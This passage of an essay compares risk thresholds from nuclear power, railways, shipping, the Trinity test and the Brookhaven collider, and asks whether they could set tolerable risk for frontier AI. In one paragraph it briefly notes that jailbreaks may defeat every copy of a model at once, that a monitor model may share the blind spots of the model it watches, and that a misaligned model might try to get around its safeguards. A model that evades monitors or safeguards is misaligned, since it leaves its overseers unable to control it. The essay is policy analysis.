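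Sources disagree about whether the figure for core damage is legally binding. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* describes it as something operators must demonstrate, whereas the Federal Railroad Administration's survey calls it an objective and not a requirement. According to the survey, France and Finland impose a binding limit that is ten times stricter. Anyone who borrows a number for AI needs to know whether it was a requirement or a goal, because an industry may miss a goal for years without consequences.

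Societal limits vary far more than individual ones. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹), a range taken from the railroad survey. The strict end is the level that Switzerland treats as negligible. The lenient end is a British limit for transporting dangerous goods, but the survey gives that limit as 10⁻⁴/*N*, which is one in ten million (10⁻⁷) for 1,000 deaths. Under the survey's formulas, regulators' thresholds for negligible risk range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹¹, and their thresholds for intolerable risk range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹.

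Part of this disagreement is only about units, since the Swiss limit applies to each 100 metres of a road tunnel and the British limit applies to a whole community beside a port, road or railway. But some of it is real, and a regulator who wants the "industry standard" for a disaster with 1,000 deaths can choose among figures that differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

### How Britain chose its numbers

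Britain's limits began with the public inquiry into a nuclear power station called Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Until then people had tended to leave such questions to experts, many of whom believed that the public could not grasp the figures or did not want to hear them.

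The Executive published its document in February 1988. It asked for comments by 6 May, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. According to a later answer in Hansard, 24 organisations and individuals had responded by late July. Michael Barnes then led a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, which examined the document closely. The Executive revised the document in 1992.

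By its own account, the Health and Safety Executive began with workers and used accident statistics to set their limit. It found that a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran higher risks. It therefore made 1 in 1,000 a year the dividing line between what is just tolerable for workers and what is not.

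The Executive reasoned that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers, which gives 1 in 10,000. It argued that workers know the risks and have some choice about them, while the public has no choice and includes especially vulnerable people. It added that 1 in 10,000 was, "as it happens", about the average risk of dying on the roads. It set the lower limit at one in a million, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, because people don't worry about a risk that small or change how they behave.

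Both ends of the scale are revealed preferences and have the usual weaknesses. Miners may have had no other work, and people may not know their odds of electrocution at home. The factor of ten between workers and the public is also a judgment, because the Executive explains why the public's limit should be lower but doesn't calculate by how much. If it had used Starr's factor of 1,000, which the railroad survey still repeats, its maximum for the public would have been one in a million, the level it now regards as hardly worth attention.

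Feasibility also influenced the numbers. Barnes wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people near Hinkley Point. The Executive kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that a new station could broadly achieve it. That is sensible regulation, but the benchmark therefore partly reflects what engineers could build in 1992.

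A regulator who copies these limits for AI therefore relies on British mining and road statistics, and on officials' inference that people's behaviour revealed acceptance of the risks. The limits still depend on accident records, but the records come from other industries.

Britain's limits still have a better claim on the people they cover than adoption figures or polls do. An accountable body proposed them in public, explained its reasoning, invited objections and answered a hostile proposal from a second inquiry. The working group included the chairman of Air Products, an industrial gas company, but also officials, a psychologist and the head of the radiation protection board. Twenty-four responses is a thin sample of public opinion, though the Executive never claimed that its document settled the matter. It wrote that final judgments belonged to the people who bear the risks as well as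 to experts, and that only public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes could decide whether to take those risks. Those institutions were British, as were nearly all the people at risk. The farmer in Malawi had no part in the process, but he didn't need one because Sizewell B was never likely to hurt him.

### How limits spread from one industry to another

The Health and Safety Executive later extended its nuclear framework to the full range of workplace risks, to make its decisions consistent. Companies began to design to the framework's numerical risk levels. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a newer type of reactor, adopts design objectives that correspond to the broadly acceptable level.

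According to Koessler and colleagues, shipping regulators calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, using company revenues to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record.

The railroad survey also borrowed its limits, and it is a useful comparison for AI because the technology was new. American railways wanted to carry liquefied natural gas and use it as fuel, but there was little accident data. Sandia's analysts compared limits from several countries and recommended those in a fire-safety standard for fixed gas plants, partly because they fell in the middle of the range. The standard sets a stricter limit for places such as schools and hospitals because they are hard to evacuate. Since a derailment leaves nobody time to evacuate, the analysts proposed a change, under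 which a risk would count as automatically acceptable only if it met the stricter limit, whoever lived nearby.

This was careful work, and it was possible because burning gas behaves much the same beside a railway as it does at a plant. It also shows how a limit gains authority as more regulators adopt it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that one in a million may be so common a limit on individual risk because most regulators copied others, so ten regulators may share a figure that only one of them chose independently.

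### From 1,000 deaths to eight billion

None of the societal limits was written for the end of humanity, but the formulas will produce an answer for any number of deaths. The Dutch rule for hazardous installations is a good one to try. It allows accidents that kill *N* or more people a frequency of at most 10⁻³/*N*² a year. For ten deaths that is 1 in 100,000, and for 100 deaths it is 1 in 10 million, so ten times the deaths means a hundredth of the frequency. For eight billion deaths it gives

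10⁻³ / (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

A regulator who allowed exactly this would expect one extinction in a period more than four trillion times the age of the universe.

Other regulators prefer a line that falls in simple proportion to the number of deaths, so that ten times the deaths means a tenth of the frequency. Starting from the same point, 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, such a line gives

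10⁻⁵ × 10 / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year.

A limit on individual risk gives a third answer. Extinction kills everyone, so if it is the only danger counted, each person's yearly risk equals the yearly chance of extinction. A yearly limit of one in a million per person then allows a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies, or 8,000 expected deaths a year.

| Rule | Permitted yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
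|---|---|---|
| Individual limit of 10⁻⁴ (UK maximum for the public) | 10⁻⁴ | 800,000 |
| Individual limit of 10⁻⁶ (UK broadly acceptable) | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| 0.1/*N* (UK maximum for transporting dangerous goods) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
| Proportional line from the Dutch starting point | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻³/*N*² (Dutch limit for installations) | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹³ |
| No accident above 1,000 deaths (Hong Kong, Belgium) | 0 | 0 |

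Excluding the answer of zero, the strictest and most lenient answers differ by a factor of more than a billion billion, mainly because the lines have different slopes. For a plant that could kill 20 people, it hardly matters whether the permitted frequency falls with the number of deaths or with its square, because two lines that meet at ten deaths are only a factor of two apart at 20. At eight billion deaths, they are a factor of 800 million apart. Dutch officials squared the number to express a dislike of large industrial accidents, and had no reason to consider what the square would imply for a disaster that kills eight billion people. The Swiss line stops at 10,000 deaths, which is perhaps the most honest way to handle the problem.

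Limits on individual risk fail for a different reason. Under them, 8,000 separate deaths a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of everyone dying count as the same risk, even though only the second could end humanity.

The choice of rule can decide whether the risk from AI counts as tolerable. The superforecasters' estimates put each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe at about 1 in 14,000 a year, so AI as a whole would fall just under Britain's maximum for a single plant. It would be tolerable under that rule as long as developers reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The AI specialists' estimates put the risk at about 1 in 1,900 a year, roughly five times the maximum. But the superforecasters' estimate for extinction alone, 0.38 percent by 2100, averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is four billion times what the proportional line allows. The industrial record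 gives officials no basis for choosing between the two rules.

Nobody could show that a developer had met the stricter limits anyway. The Health and Safety Executive warns against taking even a calculated risk of one in a million literally, because any analysis may have overlooked something. If there is one chance in a million that the analysis contains a serious mistake, a calculated risk of 10⁻¹⁴ is almost no guide to the real risk. Physicists met the same difficulty when they asked whether the first atomic test or a particle accelerator could destroy the world.

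### Whether AI is enough like the older industries

A regulator might set extinction aside and borrow limits only for smaller AI disasters. Borrowing them would still depend on AI being similar in several ways to the industries the limits came from.

Nuclear regulators could compare nuclear power with coal, and one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals is that nuclear power should pose no greater risk to society than competing ways of generating power. Frontier AI has no such competitor, and because nobody yet knows how large its benefits will be, a limit copied from nuclear power could be too strict or too lenient. The shipping regulators' method doesn't help much because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance.

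The harm from industrial accidents is also limited in area. The US nuclear goals cover individuals within a mile of the plant and the wider population within 50 miles. British inspectors require emergency plans for the surrounding area, and a power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb. Even after a terrible accident, the country can still hold an inquiry and tighten the rules. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. An industry that can learn this way can start with a limit that is somewhat wrong. Koessler and colleagues think that a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, and after the worst outcomes nobody would be able to revise it.

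The unit of a borrowed limit also matters. Flight-hours and reactor-years roughly match how danger accumulates in aviation and nuclear power. If a regulator applied the aviation figure of one in a billion per hour of operation to AI, one system running all year would have a permitted chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 114,000. With a million copies running, the same limit would permit nearly nine catastrophes a year.

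Counting by company is no better. Britain's limit applies to each plant, which works because few people live near more than one or two, but every AI developer exposes everyone to risk. If six developers shared equally the risk that the AI specialists forecast, each would impose a risk of about 1 in 11,500 a year. Each would meet the British limit, but the total risk would be the same. The railroad survey found a similar fault in the Dutch transport limit, which applies to each kilometre of track. A long route can pass with a total risk that would fail a short one, so the survey recommends judging the whole route. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the total risk from all frontier models, which governments would then have to divide among companies that each want a larger share.

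The comparison is weakest on measurement. The Health and Safety Executive gives an example of how engineers estimate a very small probability of failure for a reactor. Records of similar equipment suggest that the main pumps supplying water to the boilers fail once in 100 years. The shutdown system should then stop the reactor, and tests suggest that it fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10 million chance each year that both fail. The calculation holds only if the failures are independent, so inspectors look for a common cause, such as a power cut that would disable two back-up pumps together. If they find that risk, they may require one pump to run on electricity and the other on steam.

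AI has few known failure rates to multiply, and its safeguards may well fail together. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, may work on every copy of the model at once. If a developer uses a second model to monitor the first, both may miss the same problems because they were trained on similar data. Terrorists also look for ways around a model's safeguards, and a misaligned model might do the same, whereas a pump doesn't try to get around a shutdown system.

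The Executive was already cautious about much simpler software. In its 1992 text, it explained that engineers can't test a program on every possible input, and that designers working separately on the same problem sometimes make similar mistakes. It concluded that the best reliability anyone could justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system was one failure in 10,000 demands. For a reactor, inspectors could compensate by requiring a simple hardwired back-up. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a model whose weights have leaked, or whose instructions a terrorist has already read.

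Finally, someone has to enforce the limit. A British nuclear operator needs a licence before construction starts. Each reactor shuts down periodically for inspection and can't restart without the inspectors' consent. The inspector for a site aims to spend at least a quarter of their time there. If an old plant can't meet modern standards, the operator must justify keeping it open. Behrens and Özcan found that governments set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and that companies had to prove they met it. AI companies, by contrast, largely governed themselves, and oversight consisted mostly of voluntary commitments. A limit of one in a million constrains a company very little if the same company chooses the method, estimates the risk and declares that it has passed.

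### The case for borrowing, and how to do it

These differences are a strong objection to copying a number from another industry and treating it as the public's tolerance for AI risk. They are a weaker objection to using other industries' limits to check whether a government protects its citizens consistently, since a death in an AI-assisted pandemic is as bad as a death in a chlorine leak. If a government makes chemical companies spend millions to bring a neighbour's risk down to one in a million, it owes her an explanation for letting an AI company expose her to a hundred times as much. Koessler and colleagues make the related argument that if the limits for different dangers use the same units, society can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm.

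Borrowed limits also have the advantage of predating the AI models they would apply to. A company that has just spent a billion dollars on a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues want thresholds fixed in advance for this reason, and officials who set a limit in 1988 could not have tailored it to a particular chatbot. But a company that can't change the limit can still report a lower risk. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario such as a biological attack into steps and having separate assessors estimate each one.

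These limits are more useful for refusing AI development than for approving it. Britain's maximum of 1 in 10,000 is about the most lenient figure any regulator of hazardous industry has publicly defended. If credible estimates put the risk from one developer above that, the developer would be asking people to bear more risk than they bear from any chemical works or reactor, and would have to justify it. An estimate below the maximum would be much weaker evidence that the risk is tolerable, because the figure doesn't account for billions of people dying together.

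Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold mainly to work out where capability thresholds should be. Suppose a regulator limits each person's risk of dying in an AI-assisted pandemic to one in a million a year, and such a pandemic would kill 100 million people, or one person in 80 worldwide. The chance of one occurring in a given year could then be at most 1 in 12,500. If ten groups a year would try to cause one with a model's help, each attempt could have at most a 1 in 125,000 chance of success. Evaluators would ask which model capabilities would push the chance above that, and those capabilities would become the threshold.

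Every number in that chain is open to dispute, and under the Dutch rule the permitted chance of the same pandemic would be 1 in 10¹⁹ a year, a limit nobody could show that a safeguard meets. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a strict rule. They recommend using a risk threshold to inform decisions, alongside expert judgment and sound design, until the estimates improve. Behrens and Özcan focus more on procedures, in which a government defines the acceptable level of risk, the developer has to demonstrate safety, and outside inspectors keep checking. Those procedures are probably easier to transfer to AI than numerical limits, since an inspector can demand evidence about a model even when nobody can turn it into a probability.

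Some limits are relative rather than absolute. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB. Ziosi and colleagues compare it with the way many AI developers now reason about marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to a chosen baseline. Developers choose different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models, and the baseline changes with each release. If a rule allows each new model to be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, the danger can grow almost sevenfold over 20 releases without anyone breaking the rule. GAMAB doesn't allow that increase, but it assumes that the existing level of risk is tolerable. That assumption is easier to support for railways, which have carried passengers for generations and have published death counts, than for AI, where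 no one has established that the risk from last year's models was acceptable.

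## Limits calculated for risks to all of humanity

Regulators wrote the limits for aircraft, reactors and railways for accidents that would leave most of the world unharmed. Physicists have occasionally had to consider an accident that would kill everyone. They did so before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and again around 2000, when a new particle collider started up at Brookhaven in New York State. They had no accident record to learn from, because nobody would have survived such an accident.

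### The limit attributed to Arthur Compton

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb's heat made some of them fuse, and that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more to fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found such a reaction incredibly unlikely.

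The famous limit of about three in one million comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the paragraph. By Buck's account, Compton said he would not proceed if the chance of vaporising the earth was more than that. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

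This is weak evidence that anyone applied such a rule in 1945. Buck wrote 14 years after the test and paraphrased the limit instead of quoting it. In *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023), Philip Ball points out that many of her direct quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Her article also has Compton saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which, taken literally, implies a limit of zero.

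No known calculation produces such a figure either. In a report dated 1946, three Manhattan Project physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains, so the reaction would die out. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that their report gives no probability of catastrophe and no basis for calculating one. The report does mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and it calls for further work. When Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about the three-in-a-million figure, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

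Kent nevertheless thinks that Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to risk humanity's survival, when he could easily have done so. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since people let many errors in Sunday supplements pass. The sources support the claim that Compton later named three in a million as roughly the most he would have accepted. They don't show that anyone compared an estimate with that limit before the test, and Bethe told Horgan that Compton hadn't seen the calculations.

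Even if the limit was real, few people had reason to accept it as binding. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton accepted this risk because he feared a German bomb, which mattered less to people in Peru than to the Allies. Neither Peruvians nor the American public knew there was a decision to make. Kent observes that the figure caused no controversy when it appeared in 1959, but by then its readers knew they had survived.

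### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, wants AI companies to follow the Trinity example. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he did calculations like Compton's and found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he says companies building superintelligence should calculate "the Compton constant", the probability that we will lose control over it. He expects that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules.

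Ninety percent is 300,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. The name "Compton constant" is a little confusing, because Compton's three in a million was a limit on acceptable risk, whereas Tegmark's constant is an estimate of the risk. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) points out that the newspaper misquoted Compton's limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Horgan's article contains the same error.

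The bigger difficulty is that nobody has an equation for whether an AI system escapes control. The Trinity physicists knew how nuclei repel each other and how hot gas radiates, so they could show that any fire in the atmosphere would go out. Bethe later wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". A Compton constant for AI would depend largely on the judgment of companies with billions of dollars at stake. Publishing the figures would still be worthwhile, since outsiders could then dispute them.

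### The collider at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider smashes gold nuclei together at very high energy. In 1999 newspapers began asking whether it could destroy the planet. Physicists looked most closely at the possibility that it would create strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of an unusual kind of matter called strange matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable and form negatively charged lumps, and the collider would have to be able to make them. There are good theoretical arguments against each of these conditions.

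Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, one led by Wit Busza for Brookhaven and the other made up of Arnon Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Both used theory and evidence from cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years. If these collisions easily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have been destroyed long ago and stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. From the rate of exploding stars, Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of the collider quickly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years of operation was below one in 50 million. They called this a "safe and stringent upper bound".

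Kent multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He did the same with the bounds that Busza's group derived from the Moon's survival under more and less cautious assumptions.

| Bound on the chance of catastrophe over ten years | Probability | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
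| Dar and colleagues, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper bounds, like the 53 percent derived from four years without an AI catastrophe, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But he argues that officials who rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high. He thinks it is clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and he guesses that most people would set the limit at ten deaths or fewer.

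The head of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent defends the multiplication with two ordinary assumptions: losing many lives is at least as bad as losing the same number separately, and a gamble is no better than its average outcome. Together, these imply that a one-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120. Anyone who rejects either assumption would have to explain why deaths matter less when they come together.

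The reviewers also made more obvious mistakes. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Their bound allows a risk of up to one in 50 million for each ten-year run. Over 50 million such runs, it allows a 63 percent chance that the Earth would be destroyed. The first version of the Busza report said that a bound of one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group removed such remarks and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

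By then, as Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the original report. He knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

The bounds also depend on assumptions that are hard to check. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes one gap that Kent found. If strangelets typically lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made in the collider could destroy the Earth, while almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to have visible effects. The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kent calculates that if the risk were exactly at one of Busza's bounds, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. Applying the 95 percent standard that statisticians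 use for drug trials would triple each of those bounds.

None of this shows that the collider was dangerous, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* is careful to say. It shows how a limit came to be set by default. Laboratories with an experiment to run chose physicists to assess it, and these physicists decided for themselves what counted as reassuring. Kent wanted limits agreed before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and a debate that included experts with no stake in it. (He had a connection of his own, since CERN helped to fund his paper, though that evidently didn't soften his criticism.)

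### Kent's case for far stricter limits

Kent's stricter limits come from comparing the collider with nuclear waste. Britain's radiation protection board required waste sites to keep the risk of certain rare accidents below one in a million a year. Such an accident would typically kill about five people, so the board was allowing about five expected deaths in a million years. For an accident that kills six billion, the same number of expected deaths gives

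(10⁻⁶ × 5) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year,

or one in a million billion. Kent treats this as a ceiling, because most people would find one vast disaster worse than many small accidents with the same total toll.

He then adds people not yet born. If ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a century, extinction today would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times his earlier count, and it lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² a year. Kent calls the calculation crude. If humanity could expect only another 10,000 years, the total would be 10¹² lives and the limit about 10⁻¹⁷ a year.

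The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI averages about one in 20,000 a year, which is 50 billion times higher than even Kent's more lenient limit. No frontier developer could come close to meeting that limit if it applied to AI.

But the comparison with nuclear waste doesn't account for how much good a technology might do. A waste site serves a limited number of people and endangers a few of them. Kent's rule would hold a technology used by billions to the same total of expected deaths as one such site, even though it might do vastly more good. Countries routinely accept thousands of road deaths a year for the sake of transport. The waste limit is therefore a poor comparison for anything that might cure cancer, though it is a fair one for an experiment whose main product is knowledge of nuclear matter.

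Kent partly accepts this objection. He concedes that a collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and that this chance could outweigh a tiny risk. But he argues that benefits can't make the risk negligible. A laboratory that cites benefits has to admit that it is exposing people to a risk and argue that the risk is worth it, which Brookhaven had not done.

Others have told Kent that such strict limits would halt progress. He replies that physicists could have reduced the uncertainty about the collider through more theoretical work and cautious early experiments, if they had started in time. That answer is less helpful for AI, because more research on a collider could tighten a bound on a danger that probably didn't exist, whereas many AI researchers think the danger is real.

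Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. Kent puts the yearly chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He rightly finds the test unconvincing. A company that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. Engineers are also working on ways to deflect asteroids, so the natural risk may be avoidable.

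### How cost-benefit analysis produces a tolerance

An analyst who counts benefits can calculate a risk limit instead of copying one from a waste site. In the method Shrader-Frechette (2005) describes in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the analyst lists every risk, cost and benefit of a policy, converts each into money, and adds them up to see whether the benefits are larger than the risks and costs. To convert a benefit, the analyst finds the sum that would leave a person exactly as well off as she was before the change.

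For small risks, a person's tolerance is the benefit of the technology divided by the value of what they could lose. If a technology is worth $10,000 to a woman who values her life at $10 million, she should accept a risk of death of up to 10,000 / 10,000,000, or one in 1,000.

This fails when the benefit is very large, because extra money is worth less to people who already have plenty. That effect matters a great deal in the choice between AI-driven growth and existential risk, which the economist Charles Jones has modelled. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

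Let *c* be a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of what it is today, and suppose that she values a year of her present life at five times her yearly spending. The value of a year to her is then

*u*(*c*) = 5 + (*c*^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where being dead counts as zero. The number γ (gamma) sets how fast the value of extra consumption declines. At γ = 0 it doesn't decline at all. At γ = 1 the formula becomes 5 + ln *c*, so that every doubling of consumption is worth the same. At higher values, each doubling is worth less than the one before.

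Now suppose that AI either kills her at once, with probability *p*, or raises her consumption to *c* and her remaining years from *L* to *M*. The gamble is worth taking as long as

(1 − *p*) × *M* × *u*(*c*) ≥ *L* × 5,

so the highest risk she should accept is *p* = 1 − 5*L* / (*M* × *u*(*c*)).

| γ | Consumption rises tenfold | Consumption rises a hundredfold | Tenfold consumption and twice as many years to live |
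|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 95% | 82% |
| 1 | 32% | 48% | 66% |
| 2 | 15% | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 55% |

If γ is 2 or 3, she will accept almost the same risk whether AI makes her ten times or a hundred times richer, because she soon has everything that money can usefully buy and further wealth gives her no reason to risk her life. But a second 40 years of life is worth as much to her as the first, so a longer life raises her tolerance above 50 percent whatever γ is. Someone who expects AI mainly to produce more goods should therefore be far more cautious than someone who expects it to defeat ageing.

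All these tolerances are very high, partly because the example assumes enormous benefits. If AI raised the woman's consumption by only 10 percent, she should accept a risk of about 2 percent, almost regardless of γ. Even that is 20 trillion times Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵, though his limit covers a single year. The example also assumes that she cares only about her own life, that she is certain to receive the benefits if she survives, and that her only alternative is to go without AI forever. Changing any of these assumptions can lower the risk she should accept.

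### Deaths while waiting

The last of those assumptions is the easiest to question, since a society can also build the same AI later and more safely. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered when to develop superintelligence by weighing its risk against the deaths that AI might prevent. Arguments of this kind treat delay as causing deaths, and an example with round numbers shows how much their conclusions depend on that assumption.

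About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose a superintelligent AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. If it arrived a year later, 0.75 percent of humanity would die in the meantime. If only people now living count, and every death counts equally, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

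In the SARA survey, 80 percent of Australians supported a ten-year delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. If "catastrophe" means extinction, the delay would save an expected 4.5 percent of humanity, but 7.5 percent would die during those ten years. Most Australians were therefore wrong by this calculation, and a supporter of it might conclude that the public is too frightened of AI to see the harm of waiting.

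The respondents may have doubted the premise. If AI would prevent fewer than 60 percent of deaths, the ten-year delay is the better choice even on these terms. Sixty percent is a lot to expect from a new technology in its first year, when hospitals would still have to test and deliver treatments. Companies might also waste the extra time, and people would then die waiting without any reduction in the risk. The argument against delay is strongest when the delay is long and does little for safety, and much weaker for a pause of a few months to fix a known fault.

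Counting future people changes the result more than any of this. If Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives are counted, a year's delay is justified despite 60 million deaths if it lowers the chance of extinction by as little as one in 1.7 billion. If only living people are counted, the reduction has to be about 12 million times larger. Two analysts could agree about medicine, engineering and the odds of disaster and still recommend opposite policies, because only one of them counts people who don't yet exist.

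Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, though. AI might lower the total risk of extinction, despite its own dangers, if it could protect humanity against pandemics or nuclear war. A long delay would then endanger future generations too. The useful comparison is how humanity's chances of survival differ depending on whether AI arrives soon or later.

Kent would count future lives equally, and he suggests testing whether other people agree by asking them if it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the survivors could rebuild. People who say yes place a high value on the future, since the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same. Kent doesn't know which answer most people would give, and thinks policy should follow the majority after a proper debate.

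### Who gains, who loses and who is asked

Expected deaths leave out something that many people care about, as Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, shows with three risks to a group of 1,000 people:

- Each person separately has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, like drivers on ordinary roads.
- There is a one-in-ten chance that everyone faces a one-in-100 chance of dying, as after a release of radioactive material.
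- There is a one-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 people die together.

In each case the expected number of deaths is one, and each person's own risk is one in 1,000. If people care only about their own survival, they will pay the same to remove any of these risks, so a cost-benefit analyst should treat them alike. Linnerooth-Buyer thinks people can reasonably object to the shared disaster, either because so many die or because a single chance event decides whether everyone lives or dies. An analyst who dismisses these objections as irrational departs from a principle of cost-benefit analysis itself, that individuals are the best judges of their own welfare. An AI catastrophe would be a shared disaster on the largest possible scale.

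A further problem is that, when analysts add up gains and losses, a policy passes if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay compensation. Suppose a new AI model is worth $1,000 to each of a billion people but exposes seven billion others to a risk that each would pay $50 to avoid. The gains come to $1 trillion and the losses to $350 billion, so the model passes. The losers include the farmer in Malawi, whose $50 may reflect his poverty more than his concern about the risk.

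Analysts could instead ask how much each of the seven billion people would need to be paid to accept the risk. If the average answer were $500, the losses would be $3.5 trillion and the same model would fail. Linnerooth-Buyer notes that the gap between the two measures grows with the risk. Nobody can pay more than they own to escape certain death, and most people would refuse any sum to accept it. The two measures also make different assumptions about who has the right to decide, which economics can't settle. Asking what people would pay assumes the company may impose the risk unless others pay it not to, whereas asking what they would accept assumes they have a right not to be exposed, which is much closer to the idea of consent.

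If the expected benefits of taking a risk of extinction outweigh the expected harms, that shows at most that the gamble was good on average before the result was known. Whether that justifies imposing it on someone who would have refused is a moral question.

### What the method's defenders get right

Shrader-Frechette thinks most of these complaints blame the method for the values of its users. Cost-benefit analysis does not require an analyst to discount future lives. An analyst can give extra weight to losses suffered by the poor, or rule out options that violate rights before adding anything up. An analyst can even assign a value of minus infinity to a violation of someone's rights. Any nonzero probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so the tolerance for such a violation would be zero.

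She also asks what the critics would do instead, since she thinks the method only has to be better than the alternatives. Individuals can rely on intuition, but a society has to combine the views of millions of people, and those who praise intuition rarely explain whose should prevail when they conflict. Resources are finite and no society can remove every risk. She argues that deciding without counting costs and benefits sets no limit on what a society might spend.

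This is a good argument for doing the calculation. A company that announces that AI's benefits are "worth the risk" has already made a cost-benefit judgment, and the figures make that judgment easier to challenge. The argument about delay, for instance, became much easier to assess once it was clear that it depended on whether AI would prevent 60 percent of deaths.

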